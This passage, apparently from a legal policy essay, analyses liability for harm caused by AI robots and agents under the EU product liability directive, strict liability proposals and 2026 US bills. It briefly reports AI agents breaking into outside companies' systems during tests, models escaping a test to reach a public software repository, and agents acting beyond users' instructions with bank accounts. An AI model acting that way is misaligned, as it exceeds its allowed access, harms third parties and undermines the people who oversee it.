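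The retailer is only a deployer, and deployers as such are not liable under the directive. But it could unintentionally become a manufacturer by putting its logo on the robots, as many retailers would want to do. A court would have to decide whether the logo presents the retailer as the maker or only advertises its groceries. The retailer would also become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robots. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases the danger. Retraining pavement robots to use cycle lanes would probably qualify.

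If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists, a company that stores and dispatches the goods is liable. If the victim cannot identify any of these businesses, a distributor has one month to name one or become liable itself. These rules suit physical goods better than software delivered online. If a European customer rents a software agent directly from a server in California, there may be no importer, dispatch company or distributor, so the victim would have to pursue the developer abroad.

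Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The 1985 directive had no such rule, only a defence for things made and distributed outside any business. Charging for the software ends the exemption, and so does taking users' personal data for most purposes. A company that gives away a model to attract paying customers may also be acting commercially, since the new directive covers products supplied free of charge. If the robot's builder used a model published by volunteers, the volunteers would owe the pedestrian nothing, and the builder would be liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the robot.

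### Defects in a machine that keeps learning

A product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, but it is now also defective if it is less safe than the law requires. In 1985 the Council of the European Communities told courts to consider all the circumstances and listed three: how the producer presented the product, how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and when it entered circulation. The new, longer list includes any ability of the product to keep learning after sale, the effect of other devices connected to it, and cybersecurity requirements.

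The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that a manufacturer that gives a product "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm. The maker of Matthias's robotic dog therefore could not defend itself by saying that nobody had taught the dog to gallop.

The old directive gave the manufacturer a second defence, that the defect had probably arisen after sale. This could have defeated almost any claim over a machine that learns in its owner's house. The new directive removes the defence where the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, and being able to send updates counts as control. The manufacturer is also liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, although the directive does not otherwise oblige anyone to issue updates.

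That rule has a gap that matters in case A. Suppose the builder sent out an update that would have prevented the swerve, and the retailer never installed it. A recital treats installation by the owner as beyond the manufacturer's control, so the builder may escape liability if the robot was safe when it was sold. The pedestrian would then have to prove that the retailer was careless. This would not be difficult, but product liability was supposed to make such proof unnecessary.

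Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification restarts that period, and the European Parliament and Council accept that an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification.

### The state of knowledge

The new directive keeps the defence for undiscoverable defects, which depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the manufacturer's engineers knew. Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge accessible when the product entered circulation counted. The new one adds the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. If in 2028 researchers publish a way to detect a dangerous behaviour, a manufacturer that can still update its robots will struggle to use the defence in 2029. Article 11 joins the two times with "or", so a manufacturer might argue that it can choose the earlier one, but recital 52 mentions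 only the period of control.

For learning systems, the defence depends largely on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is one particular swerve on one particular pavement, perhaps no test would have revealed it. If it is a tendency to make sudden movements in rare conditions, specialists have long known that neural networks can have such tendencies, and the builder would have to show that no feasible amount of testing could have exposed this one. The broader description seems a better match for the statutory question of how safe the product was, and under it the defence would rarely succeed.

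### Proving a defect that nobody can explain

The pedestrian in case A still has the burden of proof but now gets help meeting it. After suing the builder and presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible, the pedestrian can have the court order the builder to disclose the relevant logs and test records. The court can also require the builder to compile them in a form that a non-specialist can follow, if the cost is proportionate, and can restrict who sees trade secrets.

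A claimant can obtain disclosure only during a lawsuit and only from the defendant. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have been broader in this respect. National law determines whether the pedestrian can see any evidence before suing, or obtain the retailer's records in a case against the builder.

The court must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- the builder fails to disclose the evidence;
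- the robot breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which includes lacking a data logger that the law requires;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances;
- despite disclosure, the pedestrian faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect, and shows that a defect is likely.

The example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A robot that swerves into a pedestrian on an open pavement looks similar. If the judge disagrees, the pedestrian can turn to the last presumption, which does not require them to explain how the AI works or why its workings make proof hard. They have to show only that a defect is likely, which is a large concession in countries where judges normally want to be close to certain. Causation should be easy to prove, because the robot visibly hit the pedestrian and courts presume the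 link when the injury is typical of the defect.

The builder can rebut each presumption, for example with a log showing that the robot swerved to avoid a dog. But if nobody can explain the swerve, the builder has little evidence for a rebuttal. In a negligence claim, the pedestrian would probably have lost for lack of the same explanation.

### How strict the liability is

Lawyers call product liability strict, which is accurate for manufacturing defects. If a robot leaves the factory with a loose wheel, a court can identify the defect by comparing the robot with others from the same line, and the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that it inspected its products carefully.

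Software rarely fails in that way. The robot that swerved may run the same model as thousands that never have, and any of them might have swerved in the same conditions. The pedestrian's complaint is therefore about the design, including the training, and there is no sound specimen to compare it with. The court has to decide how safe the design should have been. Because the definition of a defect uses the word "entitled", the court must judge what people may fairly demand, which can differ from what they actually expect. A judge will want to know whether a safer design was available, what it would have cost and whether the robot could still have delivered groceries. Under Article 7, the existence of a better robot does not by itself make this one defective. The judge's questions are close to those asked about a reasonable engineer, and the defence based on the state of knowledge brings back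 something like foreseeability.

Liability under the directive is still stricter than negligence. The word "strict" fairly describes how the directive treats the manufacturer's conduct, though it is misleading about how the directive treats design. The court judges the robot rather than its maker's conduct, so a start-up cannot defend itself by showing that it did its best with a small team. A manufacturer also cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding a warning, and it has the burden of proving that a defect was undiscoverable.

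The difference between liability for defects and liability without a defect is clearest when a system does what its designers intended. Suppose a robot steers around a toddler who has run out in front of it, but hits an adult and breaks the adult's hip. Nothing malfunctioned, and most people would have wanted the robot to steer that way. The robot was probably not defective, so the builder owes the adult nothing. The builder would be liable only under a rule that does not require a defect.

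It is harder to decide whether a robot is defective when its overall safety record is good. Suppose these robots injure one pedestrian in every five million deliveries and human couriers injure one in every million. The builder will argue that the robots have made the public safer. The pedestrian will answer that people are entitled to expect a robot not to hit someone standing in plain view. The text supports both arguments, since Article 7 concerns the safety of the product as a whole, while the recital on learning systems concerns the behaviour that caused the harm. The pedestrian has the better argument when the robot makes a mistake that no attentive courier would make, because the presumption for obvious malfunctions applies to the individual accident. Similarly, an exploding bottle is defective even if the brand's bottles seldom explode, though the comparison is imperfect because the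 bottle that explodes usually has a flaw that the others lack.

Identical copies could also make the first successful claim unusually valuable. A recital lets courts treat a product as defective without examining it if it belongs to the same series as a product already proved defective. The recital is aimed at products that must be especially safe, such as life-sustaining medical devices. If courts extended it to robots, a judgment that one robot was defective could apply to every robot in its series, and builders would have a strong reason to settle the first claim.

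### The losses that fall outside

Only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. Injury now includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Privacy breaches, discrimination and pure economic loss do not qualify by themselves. Victims keep any claims they have under other laws.

Bank customers already face the financial part of this gap. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The bank has also moved to stop outside agents from operating accounts directly (Faridi, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*, 2026). A reporter told CBS News that customers often share their passwords in breach of the bank's terms (*AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*,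 2026). Some agents appear to have gone beyond their instructions, although Reuters could not immediately verify this (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). By late November, Citi and Bank of America were giving similar warnings (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026).

These are American banks, but the new directive would not help a European customer either. Suppose a defective agent deletes a customer's family photographs and sends the customer's savings to a stranger. The agent's developer must pay the cost of recovering the photographs, unless a backup makes recovery free. The developer owes nothing for the savings under product liability, because that loss is purely financial. To recover the savings, the customer would need a claim in contract, in negligence or under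 banking law. Agents now handle purchases and payments, so lost money is one of the most predictable harms they can cause, but the directive covers it only when it results from an injury, damaged property or lost data.

The EU has settled that the purchasing agent in case B is a product and that its developer is a manufacturer, but the firm's claim still fails for two reasons. The firm is a company, so it cannot claim, and its two days of lost sales are pure economic loss, which even a sole trader could not recover. The claim would also fail if the agent had wiped the ordering system's records, because the directive excludes data used for work, even when the owner also uses them privately.

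The other large exclusion is temporary. Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the new directive's original wording, "after 9 December", to "after 8 December", so that it covers products launched on the 9th. If the retailer's robot was already in use in 2025, the pedestrian cannot rely on the directive's right to disclosure or its presumptions. The pedestrian might argue that a later update or continued learning had substantially modified the robot and so made it a new product. Courts will probably face that argument early, because many of the robots and agents now in use went on sale before the deadline.

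### Which countries are ready

Hungary wrote the directive into national law in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer. Januschewsky reports that Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament on 23 October, but by 4 December there was still no government bill.

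Eleven of the other countries in the survey had drafts: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. The Dutch and Slovak bills were the most advanced and on course for adoption in the autumn. Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia and Romania had taken first steps without publishing a draft. Reed Smith found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

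States may not give victims more or less protection than the directive provides, except where it allows them to. It allows them to exclude the defence based on the state of knowledge, as Finland will continue to do. A Finnish pedestrian could therefore win against a builder that would escape liability in Germany. Other differences might not be permitted. Finland and Sweden propose an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for the presumptions. Finland would also let courts order only how a defendant presents existing evidence, while Denmark would let them order new documents, according to a comparison by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026). The Finnish limit seems to conflict with a recital under which evidence includes documents that the defendant has to create.

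In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The court would apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows. A pedestrian hit by a robot could still claim for a defective product but would have no firm right to see the builder's logs. Someone harmed by a purely cloud-based agent might first have to argue that software is a movable thing.

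## Strict liability for those who build or run the system

Under product liability, a victim still has to show that the product was defective. Supporters of a stricter rule would drop that requirement too. They argue that some activities hurt people however careful everyone is, and that whoever creates such a risk and profits from it should pay for the harm. If a robot steered around a toddler and broke an adult's hip, the adult would have a claim under this rule, even though the robot did what its designers intended.

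Part of the appeal of strict liability is fairness, since a retailer that replaces couriers with robots keeps the savings while people on the pavement bear some of the danger. There is also an economic argument. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that training and deploying the most advanced systems puts outsiders at risk, and that liability deals with this problem directly because the company has to pay for the harm.

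### Tigers, dynamite and cars

The law already imposes strict liability for a few dangerous things. In many jurisdictions the owner of a tiger must compensate anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*. For tame animals, common-law courts traditionally held keepers strictly liable only if they knew that the particular animal was dangerous, for example that a dog tended to bite. A legislature could follow the tiger rule and impose strict liability for every system of a dangerous kind, or follow the dog rule and impose it on a developer only once the developer knows that its agent breaks into other people's computers.

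Blasting is the standard American example of strict liability. Builders need explosives for tunnels and mines, but even a careful blaster can't guarantee where the debris will land. Courts allow the blasting but make the blaster pay for the damage.

Germany's rule for cars has had more influence on European proposals. It makes a car's keeper pay for injuries that the car causes in operation, unless the cause was force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The keeper is whoever uses the car for their own purposes and controls that use, normally its owner. Insurance is compulsory. The statute caps compensation for injuries at €5 million per accident, or €10 million if an automated driving function was responsible. Lawmakers traditionally exempted vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres an hour as too little danger to justify the rule, but in 2021 they removed the exemption for vehicles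 that are driving themselves.

The case for holding car keepers strictly liable is that cars in large numbers are certain to injure people and that keepers can insure against it. Cars are not exceptionally dangerous in the way tigers and dynamite are, so a supporter of strict liability for delivery robots doesn't have to show that the robots are exceptionally dangerous.

### The operator in the European designs

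The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, which rejected electronic persons in 2019, recommended strict liability for technology that operates outside private spaces and can typically cause significant harm. The group based this on how often and how badly a machine might hurt people, not on novelty alone, and wanted the law to treat people hurt by new technology like those hurt by comparable older dangers. It had in mind objects of some weight and speed moving through public places, such as delivery robots. It thought strict liability was usually a poor fit for smart home appliances, and for surgical and industrial robots that work in a confined space, where a contract or workers' compensation already protects the few people exposed.

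The liable person would be the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk of running the system and benefits from running it. Two businesses might fit this description. The experts called the one that mainly decides how to use the system the "frontend" operator, and the one that continuously defines its features and provides essential support the "backend" operator. In case A the retailer is the frontend operator, and the builder, which sends the robots their updates, is the backend operator. Under the experts' proposal, the operator with more control would be liable. They expected updates to matter more, and the user's choices less, as systems became more autonomous.

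An injured pedestrian has no way of knowing which company has more control. The experts therefore wanted legislators to name the liable operator in advance. For the most automated cars, they suggested the provider that runs the system, which would be listed in a national register.

Parliament turned these ideas into a draft regulation in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, a resolution it passed on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Axel Voss was the rapporteur. By then Parliament had abandoned the idea of electronic persons, and it based its draft on the position that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

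The operator of a high-risk system would have been strictly liable for harm from its "physical or virtual" activity. The operator could have escaped liability only by proving force majeure, not by proving that it took care or that the system had acted autonomously. Parliament defined a system as high-risk if, when operating autonomously, it had a significant potential to cause harm that is random and goes beyond what people can reasonably expect. An annex would have listed all such systems, and the Commission would have kept it up to date. Operators of unlisted systems would have been liable only if they were at fault, but they would have had to prove that they were not.

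Frontend and backend operators would each have owed the victim the whole sum, and the one that paid could have recovered part of it from the other according to their degrees of control. But Parliament excluded backend operators that product liability law already covered. This would have exempted many of them, because the company that sends a robot its updates usually also built it. In case A, the retailer would probably have been the only business facing strict liability.

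Both kinds of operator would have needed insurance. Compensation would have been limited to €2 million for death or injury, and to €1 million for damaged property or for significant "immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss. These limits applied to the combined compensation for everyone harmed in the same operation of the system. If a driverless bus crashed and 20 passengers each had injuries worth €300,000, they would have received €100,000 each from the €2 million. In Germany, the cap for paid passenger services rises by €600,000 for each injured passenger beyond the eighth. For the same crash, it would be €17.2 million, enough to pay everyone in full.

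The reference to virtual activity and economic loss would have given the firm in case B a possible basis for a claim, which the 2019 recommendations did not. The claim could still have succeeded only if the Commission listed purchasing agents as high-risk and a court accepted that two days of lost sales resulted from immaterial harm. In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive instead of taking up Parliament's draft.

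After the Commission announced that it would withdraw the directive, Parliament's legal affairs committee received *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study by Andrea Bertolini, the Italian legal scholar who had criticised the expert group in 2021. The study renewed the case for strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator liable to the victim. After paying, the operator would recover what it could from the other businesses involved. Businesses are far better placed than an injured pedestrian to know who did what. This is close to the "risk management approach" that Parliament mentioned in 2017, except that the law would decide who the defendant is before the accident.

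### Abnormally dangerous activities in American law

In the United States, strict liability might not require a new statute, because courts already impose it on "abnormally dangerous" activities, which older cases call "ultrahazardous". The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, has published two versions of the test for such activities. The version from the 1970s has six factors: the likelihood of harm, its probable severity, whether reasonable care could remove the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and its value to the community. The current version requires that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage.

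Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI should be treated as an ultrahazardous activity. Models are becoming better at breaking into computer systems, and their guardrails will always be imperfect, so some risk to digital infrastructure remains whatever anyone does. Under strict liability, judges and juries would not have to interpret cutting-edge research to decide what a careful developer does. Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the user running it could each be liable for the full damage.

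Porcaro's main example is an OpenAI test in which an agent broke into several outside services. It is a poor example for his purpose because, by his account, OpenAI tested the model with few safeguards and took nearly a week to learn that it was responsible. A claimant would use those facts to prove negligence. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to the leak of a toxic chemical from a railway tank car, because ordinary care would have prevented it. To support strict liability, Porcaro needs an example of an intrusion that happened despite every reasonable precaution.

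The condition about common usage is harder to meet. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, but many people and businesses use agents. American drivers are not strictly liable for ordinary accidents, largely because driving is so common, and deployers of agents could make the same argument. Developers could argue instead that they are only manufacturers. Posner wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, and that a manufacturer does not carry on such an activity merely because its product becomes dangerous in someone else's hands. A developer that tests its own agent is plainly carrying on the activity itself, but the developer in case B could use Posner's argument because it supplied an agent for another company to use.

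In *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful.

The biggest obstacle for the firm in case B is that the current test requires physical harm, meaning injury to a person or damage to land or tangible property. Losing the use of an ordering system for two days is neither. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that most tort liability concerns harm in the physical world, which has made it hard to sue software developers. Porcaro admits that his proposal "isn't a slam-dunk" for this reason. He thinks courts might stretch the doctrine, especially where an intrusion leads to physical harm, and notes that state legislatures could change it.

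The pedestrian in case A has the right kind of injury but would struggle to show that a robot moving at walking pace creates a "highly significant" risk. The current American doctrine therefore probably helps neither victim. England's equivalent comes from *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. It is even narrower, because English courts now use it only to protect interests in land.

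### What the American proposals of 2026 require

In the autumn of 2026, members of Congress proposed several liability laws after AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into outside systems. Most would still require some kind of fault.

On 29 September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. He chaired a hearing on the subject the next day. If an AI product is made recklessly and crashes a hospital's emergency room, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Recklessness normally means consciously taking an unjustified risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

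*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced the bill by 1 October. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), lists its terms. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability only if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. A deployer would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss. The test for developers is therefore closer to negligence than Hawley's word "reckless" suggests.

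Even so, this bill might help the firm in case B more than strict liability for physical harm would. The hacking law already counts revenue lost when service is interrupted as a loss, so the two days of sales would qualify for compensation. At present the firm would have to prove intent, which is hard when an agent acted on its own, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Under the bill, the firm could point to missing safeguards instead.

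Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on 7 October with a discussion draft called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Stanciuc, it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which is strict liability in the full sense. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The firm in case B is such a third party.

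Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at Hawley's hearing to adopt strict liability for AI developers. In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a model bill that would make developers liable as manufacturers of defective products. The bill would also rule out the defence that a model "acted on its own".

| Proposal | Would a careful developer still be liable? | Status |
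|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act | no, if its safeguards were reasonable | Senate bill, introduced by 1 October 2026 |
| Trahan's CLAIM Act | yes | House discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| Ohm's recommendation | yes | Senate testimony, 30 September 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | yes, if the model is defective | model text for legislators, July 2026 |
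| Trump America AI Act | no, if it met a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | Senate discussion draft, March 2026 |

The terms of the Trump America AI Act come from Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that combined a duty of care with federal power to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on its wording, such a law might stop state legislatures from adopting Porcaro's idea.

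### Which systems count as dangerous

The expert group's emphasis on weight, speed and public places works well for robots but leaves out the agent in case B. Using the AI Act's high-risk categories would produce odd results, because the EU chose them partly to protect people's rights. An employer's software for sorting job applications would fall under strict liability, but the purchasing agent that shut down another firm's ordering system probably would not.

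Parliament's annex would have given businesses certainty, but any list of products will work poorly for general-purpose agents. A model that summarises invoices is harmless until somebody gives it network access and lets it act without approval. Legislators could follow Posner and define the activity instead of the product, for example by imposing strict liability on anyone who lets software act on other people's computer systems without a human approving each step. That would cover case B but not the invoice summariser, even if both used the same model.

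Even under strict liability, a retailer can pay less compensation for robots than for couriers if the robots are much safer. Suppose, as before, that couriers injure one pedestrian in every million deliveries and robots one in every five million. Over ten million deliveries, the couriers injure ten people, and if half of those accidents involved carelessness, the retailer pays five of them. The robots injure two people, and the retailer pays both. The objection that a stricter rule for robots punishes the safer choice would have more force if the robots were only slightly safer. The retailer could then pay more in total for robots, because it would owe compensation even for accidents that would cost it nothing if a careful human had caused them.

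### Dividing the bill between developer and deployer

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI labs are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill based on product liability, would also put primary responsibility on developers. A deployer could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

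Pearson (2026), in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, proposes protecting end users from all negligence claims because AI models are so complex and unpredictable. This is reasonable for someone who switches on a household robot, but much less so for the retailer in case A, which may have sent its robots along a crowded pavement at rush hour to save ten minutes.

Contracts can change how liability is divided between developers and deployers. A large developer can require its business customers to reimburse it for every claim, so that a small deployer ends up paying for a fault in the model. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void such clauses where they shift a frontier developer's liability onto others.

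Bertolini's single defendant is the simplest arrangement for the pedestrian, as long as that defendant is insured. Otherwise, the pedestrian is better off when the retailer and the builder each owe the full sum, because one of them may be bankrupt. The solvency condition in the AI LEAD Act suggests a compromise in which the law names one operator to pay first and lets the victim claim from the others only if that operator cannot pay.

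### Misuse by third parties

Older strict liability rules differ on whether the person responsible for a dangerous thing remains liable when a criminal uses it to cause harm. In *Yukon Equipment v Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Supreme Court of Alaska held the company that stored the explosives strictly liable. Under German law, by contrast, a car thief takes the keeper's place as the liable party, and the keeper remains liable only if the keeper's own fault made the theft possible.

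In its 2020 draft, Parliament chose a middle course for systems that were not high-risk. The operator would have had to pay for harm caused by an outsider's tampering if the outsider could not be traced or had no money.

The choice matters a great deal for AI developers. Porcaro mentions that state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's model Claude in an attempt to break into American government systems. Under the Alaskan approach, Anthropic would pay for any damage from such an attack. Under the German approach, Anthropic would be liable only if its carelessness had made the attack possible. The hackers would owe the damages, but in practice nobody collects damages from a foreign intelligence service. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious and criminal misuse.

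The Alaskan rule makes sense for explosives, since theft is one of the main reasons for locking them up. It is harder to defend for a general-purpose model with millions of users, because the developer would be liable for the harm from any crime users commit with it. Strict liability is easier to justify when an agent does harm that nobody asked for, as in case B. When a user deliberately causes harm, the German rule seems fairer, since it still holds a developer liable for careless safeguards.

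### Open models

Developers of open models publish the numerical weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot monitor, update or switch off those copies, and users can remove their safety restrictions. The copies therefore have no backend operator, and a rule that holds whoever controls a system liable applies only to the person running it.

That is often enough. If the company in case B built its purchasing agent on an open model, it still chose the task, granted the network access and hoped to benefit from cheaper supplies. Cases are harder when the person running the model is anonymous or has no money. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has spoken of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open-source models, Kahn reports. Porcaro's proposal would let some victims sue the company that hosts the model, but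 it would not help against an attacker who runs the model on their own computer.

The Future of Life Institute would keep the original developer liable as the manufacturer unless someone altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Removing safety restrictions is a well-known practice, so a court would probably find it foreseeable, and the developer would remain liable for a version it never saw. Kahn warns that strict liability could limit open-source development.

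A narrower rule could follow the law on animals. Under England's Animals Act 1971, a keeper who loses an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. By analogy, a person who downloads an open model and runs it would take over responsibility from the developer. But Kahn reports that Anthropic has said small models might soon be able to copy themselves. If an agent spread to other people's computers without their knowledge, those people would not become its keepers, and the last person to run it deliberately would still be liable.

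## The view that existing law and regulation are enough

Many businesses and centre-right politicians oppose electronic persons, easier proof for claimants and strict liability, all of which would change who pays for harm by autonomous systems. They expect safety regulation to prevent most accidents, and courts to deal with the rest under existing rules. In Europe, the safety regulation is the AI Act, and courts would apply fault liability and the new rules on defective products.

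### The case for adding nothing

Judges have often applied old principles to new machines, extending the duty of care from the ginger beer case, *Donoghue v Stevenson*, to products that nobody had invented at the time. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's 2026 statement likewise treats AI as new facts for the existing law of negligence. Agence Europe reported that when members of the European Parliament discussed the AI Liability Directive, a Liberal said many stakeholders wanted the Commission to withdraw it because they knew of no case that current law didn't cover. That point was reasonable while few agents acted on their own, but it has less force now that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all reported that their models got into real companies' systems during tests (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

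A safety rule can keep a robot off the pavement until somebody has tested it, whereas a lawsuit begins only after someone has been hurt. The economist Steven Shavell cites estimates that the legal and other costs of the liability system come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive (*liability for accidents*, 2008). Ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply, so Shavell argues that the justification for liability must lie largely in making injurers more careful. If regulation already made developers careful, extra liability would mostly be a costly way of moving money to victims.

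New liability rules bring uncertainty too, because courts make mistakes. A company that fears a court will wrongly find it careless may spend too much on precautions. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that this risk can also discourage useful activity, and that in some circumstances a company that complies with safety regulation should owe no damages. Most European opponents of new liability rules would instead keep existing liability alongside the AI Act.

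Some who hold this view only want to wait before adding new laws. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in April 2025 that the EU needed to implement the AI Act fully before proposing new rules (Euronews, 2025). Parliament's internal market committee wanted to see data on how the AI Act and the product liability directive worked before considering further laws, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. Waiting would help legislators address real gaps, but anyone harmed in the meantime would have to rely on existing law.

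### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, asked why societies leave some risks to lawsuits and put others under regulators. The answer depended on four things:

- whether a public authority or the people running the activity know more about its risks;
- whether an injurer could pay for all the harm it might do;
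- whether an injurer might never face a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

Pollution is a risk that suits regulation. Dewees (1992), in *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation*, explains that one agency can study a pollutant once, instead of every victim proving the same facts in a separate trial. Polluters may be unable to pay for the damage, and many victims never sue because each loses little or falls ill years later. Even a serious case can fail on causation. If a factory's emissions raise the local rate of lung cancer by a third, only a quarter of the patients are ill because of the factory. Each patient's cancer therefore probably has another cause, and under the traditional rule none of them can recover damages.

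Shavell modelled the comparison mathematically in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. But the company has assets of only *y*, and a victim sues only with probability *q*. The company therefore minimises *x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*, where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If a developer with £1 billion in assets could cause £10 billion of harm and has a 50% chance of being sued, it takes only as much care as it would if it were certain to pay £500 million for an accident.

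A regulator can avoid this problem by ordering companies to take care. But in the model the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, based on the average risk. That standard demands too much of the safer companies and too little of the more dangerous ones.

Shavell found that using both liability and regulation is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need if it acted alone, because the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous companies to exceed it. Liability adds nothing if companies have so little money, or are so unlikely to be sued, that the threat never makes them exceed the standard. Regulation is unnecessary if victims always sue and companies can always pay damages in full.

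### Frontier developers on the four tests

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models, know more about those models than any official. Regulators have also been slow to specify what a safe system looks like. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for technical standards on high-risk AI, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Developers' greater knowledge is therefore a reason to prefer liability to regulation, though a weaker one than in most industries, since even OpenAI was slow to notice its own agent's intrusions. There are also so few frontier developers that a regulator could examine each one, which removes much of the disadvantage it has in Shavell's model.

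Whether a developer can pay compensation depends on the harm. A large developer can afford to compensate the pedestrian in case A and the firm in case B. It could not pay for a pandemic that someone engineered using its model, and a company facing certain bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the damage is ten or a hundred times its assets. Regulation is better suited to such catastrophes, because a duty to test a model doesn't depend on the company's wealth.

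Developers may also avoid being sued. The victim of an intrusion may not know whose agent did it, and if an agent causes a million people to lose £20 each, hardly any of them will hire a lawyer. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim, but it still has to find out what happened. Soares reports that in May 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and that OpenAI failed to send the EU the incident report required by the AI Act.

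Administrative costs favor liability for deployers and regulation for frontier developers. Liability leads to legal costs only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to pay inspectors every year. Inspecting every business that deploys an agent would be very expensive and mostly find nothing wrong, but inspecting a handful of frontier developers would cost little compared with the harm they could cause.

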